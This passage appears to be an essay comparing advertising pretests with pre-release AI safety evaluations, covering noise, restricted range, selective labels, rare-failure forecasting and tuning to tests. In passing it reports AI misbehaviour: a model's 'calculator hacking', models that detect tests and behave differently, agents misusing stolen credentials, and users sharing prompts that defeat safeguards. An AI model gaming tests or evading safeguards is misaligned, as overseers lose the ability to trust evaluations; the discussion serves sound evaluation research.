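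Van Pelt reports that major television advertisers wanted pretests to give more consistent scores when repeated. In the example above, better sales data would help more. Raising the pretest's reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the observed correlation from 0.29 to 0.31, while raising the reliability of the sales estimates from 0.3 to 0.6 increases it from 0.29 to 0.42.

However, noisy sales figures explain little of the off-air tests' poor result of 63%, because the ARF used only pairs with a significant sales difference of at least 8%.

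AI developers have even less reason than advertisers to blame a wrong forecast on chance in the outcome. GPT-5.4's real rate of calculator hacking corresponds to about 246 cases in 700,000 replies, and a count of that size has a margin of error of about 12%. That is too small to explain why OpenAI's forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

### Scores that are too similar

A test also looks weaker when everything that reaches the market has a similar score. The standard formula for this restriction of range is

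r′ = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)).

Here *r* is the correlation across all the commercials a company tested, and r′ is the correlation across those it aired. The spread of scores among the aired commercials, divided by the spread among all of them, is *u*. When the spread halves, a correlation of 0.5 falls to

0.5 × 0.5 / √(1 + 0.25 × (0.25 − 1)) ≈ 0.28.

If a company airs only about the top quarter of its commercials by pretest score, the spread of scores among the aired commercials is half that of the full set. For two random aired commercials, the one with the higher score would then be the better one only 59% of the time, compared with 67% in the full set.

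Released AI models may differ even less, because developers often keep working on a model until its evaluations look acceptable. If every model gets the same score, as with the perfect scores on extremism prompts in the study by Williams and colleagues, the scores can't correlate with real rates, even if a much worse model would score lower on the same test.

An unusually wide range, by contrast, raises a correlation. Doubling the spread, for example, raises a correlation of 0.5 to 0.76. A wide range raised both ARSgroup's correlation across brands and OpenAI's correlation across kinds of misbehaviour.

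Researchers can correct for both noise and restricted range, but personnel psychologists have shown that it is easy to overcorrect. Employers who validate a hiring test see the job performance of only the people they hired, so researchers routinely adjust the correlation between test scores and performance upwards. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that these adjustments had been far too large.

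*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), by the same researchers, explains the problem more plainly. About 80% of the studies had tested current employees, whom employers had mostly hired on other grounds, so the range of test scores was hardly restricted. Yet researchers had applied corrections from studies of job applicants, where restriction can be severe. With more appropriate corrections and newer data, the estimated correlation between general mental ability tests and job performance fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Sackett and colleagues make no correction for restricted range unless they have a sound basis for estimating how large it should be, and critics object that they now correct too little.

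Advertising shows why that rule is sensible. Lodish and colleagues found no strong relationship between pretest scores and sales, which would be consistent with a correlation of 0.2. A defender of pretests could make that weak correlation look strong with two unverified assumptions. Assuming that the sales data had a reliability of 0.3 raises it to 0.37, and assuming also that selection had halved the spread of scores raises it to 0.62.

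### Outcomes that nobody sees

Nobody learns how rejected commercials or withheld models would have done, a problem that statisticians call selective labels. Lenders face it too, because they never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes research in which evaluating lending algorithms only on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of their accuracy for all applicants. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the test that would settle the diagnosis.

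The table shows how a company might pretest 100 commercials and air 76 of them.

| | Would succeed | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Aired | 72 | 4 |
| Rejected | 8 | 16 |

The pretest is right about 88 of the 100 commercials, but the company sees only the first row, so it never learns that it avoided 16 failures or scrapped eight good commercials. A worthless pretest could produce the same first row at a company where only about 5% of commercials would fail without any screening.

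The company could find out whether its pretest works by airing a few rejected commercials, chosen at random, in one region. Six of them would include four failures on average if the pretest were the one in the table, but usually none if it were the worthless one. An AI developer can't release a model it considers dangerous just to check an evaluation. It can try the model in limited, monitored use, or run the evaluation on older models whose behaviour in use it already knows, but neither shows what the withheld model would have done if released to the public.

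A warning can also look false because someone acted on it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a system that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the prediction looks wrong in the records.

Similarly, if an evaluation predicts 40 bad replies per 100,000 and the developer retrains the model until it produces five, the original forecast will look eight times too high. To judge the evaluation fairly, the developer should compare the result with a new forecast for the final version. A developer that adds a monitor to block bad replies should also count the replies it blocks. Without such records, a developer could excuse any false alarm by claiming to have fixed the problem.

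### What a modest test is worth

Even a pretest that is wrong almost half the time can pay for itself when one commercial would earn much more than the other. In many pairs, though, neither would. If only 30% of pairs truly differ, the better commercial in those pairs sells 20% more, and a pretest picks it 80% of the time, the average gain over tossing a coin is

0.30 × (0.80 − 0.50) × 20% = 1.8%

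of the weaker commercial's sales. If those sales are £10 million, the pretest adds £180,000 in sales on average, or £54,000 in profit at a 30% margin. At the 63% accuracy of the ARF's off-air tests, it would still add about £23,000 in profit. But if the better commercial sells only 2% more, even the 80% test adds just £5,400, which may not cover its cost.

A pretest's accuracy depends partly on how much the advertiser spends on it. *Determining Sample Size for Pretesting Comparative Effectiveness of Advertising Copies* treats the choice of sample size as a trade-off, because more respondents give a better chance of identifying the best advertisement but cost more.

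The same calculation works for common, minor faults in AI models. Suppose a developer repeatedly chooses between two versions of a model, and in 30% of these choices one version would give 1,000 fewer bad replies a day. An evaluation that picks the better version in 80% of those cases prevents an average of 90 more bad replies a day per choice than a coin toss would.

Averages are a poor guide when a single failure could be catastrophic. An advertiser can recover the loss from a bad choice by choosing better later, but good decisions about later releases would not undo the harm from an AI model that helped someone carry out a biological attack.

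### Failures too rare to appear in a test

For the failure that Williams and colleagues use as an example, which happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance of appearing in a simulation of one million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10%. For a 95% chance, the developer would need about 30 million conversations. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that behaviour almost impossible to observe in testing will occur once enough people use a model. A pretest of 400 viewers also misses the one viewer in 10 million with an extraordinary reaction, but that viewer hardly affects sales.

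Evaluators can learn something about failures they haven't seen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to each test prompt, rather than only recording whether it did. That probability may be small but above zero even for a prompt the model nearly always refuses. The paper then extrapolates from the highest probabilities in the test to the highest one in a much larger set of prompts.

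Their method assumes that −ln *p* for the most dangerous prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the factor is 0.75.

| Number of prompts | −ln *p* | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.9 | 2% |

Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecasting on Claude models with prompts that sought instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability that any one prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. But the average error was a factor of about 50,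 so some forecasts were far off. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and the experiments did not include attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

Another problem arises when an evaluator tests each step of a dangerous task separately and sees no successes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much reassurance such a record provides. In one example, an AI agent has failed all ten of its attempts at each of a task's four steps. The evaluator wants to be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in real use.

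If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports that conclusion for at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a step as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports it for only ten. An agent that still has a stolen password after someone blocks its next move is closer to the second case. Both figures hold only if the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, which the test can't establish.

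### Tuning to the test

A score can lose its predictive validity once people start working to raise it. Suppose a commercial's pretest score is the sum of its selling power and the effect of features that please respondents without affecting sales. If the two are uncorrelated and have the same standard deviation, the score's correlation with selling power is 1/√(1 + 1) ≈ 0.71. Agencies then learn which features please respondents, and some use them heavily. If this triples the standard deviation of the features' effect, then even with the same test, the correlation falls to 1/√(1 + 9) ≈ 0.32.

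Some features of a commercial can raise its test score without making it more effective. Ogilvy complained that celebrities tended to raise recall without making people prefer the brand, and Smith's warning about following all of a test firm's advice concerns the same risk. An agency may revise a commercial a few times after a pretest, but it has to pay for each revision and for another test.

A developer can tune an AI model to a test far more thoroughly than an advertiser can tune an ad, because training can adjust the model many thousands of times towards whatever earns a high score. If the developer trains on a benchmark's questions, or on very similar ones, the model may improve much more on the benchmark than on users' tasks. Something similar can happen without anyone trying to cheat, as when OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train and to test the GPT-4o update.

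A model can also learn a test by accident. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) notes that a language model's training text includes psychological tests and descriptions of how people answer them. It argues that a score is evidence of an ability only after researchers have ruled out other ways the model could have produced it. One proposed check is to have at least two other language models from a different developer forecast the result, including, if possible, one that predates the study. If they can forecast it from their training text, the model under test may also have relied on its training text.

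Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of training, writing new ones regularly and checking whether gains on familiar tests also appear in production. Advertisers can't keep a pretest secret as easily, because the firm that runs it sells advice along with the score.

### How models differ from commercials

In some ways, AI developers are better placed than advertisers to validate their tests. They can grade millions of real replies and give two models the same conversation. An advertiser can't show two commercials to the same viewer without the first affecting the response to the second.

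But the million or so conversations in OpenAI's study covered only four models, and so only three changes from one model to the next. Someone guessing at random whether a particular misbehaviour would become more or less common at each change would have a one in eight chance of being right all three times. OpenAI's results were more precise than ARSgroup's, but ARSgroup had results for 332 commercials. To find out whether an evaluation can pick the safer of two models, OpenAI needs data from more models rather than more conversations with the same four.

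More data also doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), whose examples come from automated driving, argues that evaluations of deployed AI can fail despite plentiful data. The recorded event may not represent the ability being evaluated, or two systems may have had different opportunities to fail. For example, an agent with twice as many recorded file deletions as another may have worked on twice as many tasks that involved files.

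Other differences make AI evaluations harder than pretests. A model may detect a test and behave differently, which a commercial can't do. A company can air the same commercial it tested, but a developer may change a model's instructions and safeguards after the evaluation or during use. Some users also look for prompts that defeat the safeguards, whereas television viewers have no comparable reason to make a commercial fail. Users share the prompts that work, so a failure that is rare in an evaluation can quickly become common.

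An AI model can also do much more harm than a bad commercial, which mostly wastes money. A model with access to tools can damage computer systems or help people hurt others. Developers therefore have the fewest outcomes to learn from where a mistake would do the most harm.

### How far the comparison holds

Advertising and AI can be compared because of how companies use tests, even if a commercial and a model have nothing in common. In both industries, companies use tests to decide what to release, often validate those tests themselves, and may rely on a test before anyone has shown that it predicts what happens after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between AI models' results before release and their performance in real use. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across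 more than 300,000 real interactions. The advertising record shows how such a gap can persist, and it includes studies that looked convincing until someone examined their design.

The case against carrying findings over from ads to AI models is that a test is valid only for a particular purpose and population. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes this argument about giving AI models psychological and educational tests designed for people, which it compares to using the SAT, an American university admissions test, to assess young children. If a test can lose its validity when it is given to small children instead of teenagers, a finding about shoppers and soup commercials can't show how accurate an AI evaluation is.

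Advertising is also a somewhat arbitrary choice of comparison. Hiring tests resemble AI evaluations in ways that pretests don't, because job candidates can recognise a test, prepare for it and behave better than they will at work. Sackett and colleagues estimate that, among hiring methods, structured interviews, in which employers ask every candidate the same planned questions, have the highest correlation with job performance, at 0.42. A method with that correlation picks the better of two random candidates 64% of the time, close to the ARF's off-air average. Methods specific to the job, such as tests of job knowledge, tended to predict performance better than tests of general traits. By analogy, an AI evaluation that uses real tasks might predict behaviour better than a general benchmark, but developers would have to check this on AI models.

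These objections rule out using accuracy figures from advertising pretests for AI evaluations. The formulas for noise and restricted range still apply, as does the need to account for missing outcomes, because none of these depends on what the test measures.

*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) proposes that AI evaluators also borrow from another field, stated-preference economics, which uses surveys to estimate what people would pay for things without a market price, such as cleaner rivers. Because economists often can't check the answers against real payments, they check whether the answers vary as they should. For example, people should be less willing to support a policy as its cost rises, and should value a large improvement at least as much as a smaller one that it includes.

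Alexander and Kling gave six AI models a published survey about water quality and asked them to advise a household on whether to vote for a policy at different tax levels. In the first round, which assumed an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years. When asked instead for the highest acceptable tax, it gave median answers between $575 and $1,650, even though the household's income had been raised to $100,000. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, responded sensibly to price and passed every other test of this kind that the researchers could score, but their average estimates of what the policies were worth were about four and six times those from human respondents.

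Evaluators could use similar checks before release, when they don't yet have real outcomes. A model should become less willing to help as a request becomes more clearly harmful, and its answer shouldn't change because of irrelevant differences in wording. A model that fails such a check has a problem whatever its benchmark score. Alexander and Kling stress that passing shows that the answers are coherent, not that they are correct.

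Economists can sometimes compare the values people state with what they actually pay, but an AI model makes no payments. Alexander and Kling suggest that the equivalent for a model is whether its statements match its actions. A developer can check this by comparing the model's answers in an evaluation with its actions in production.
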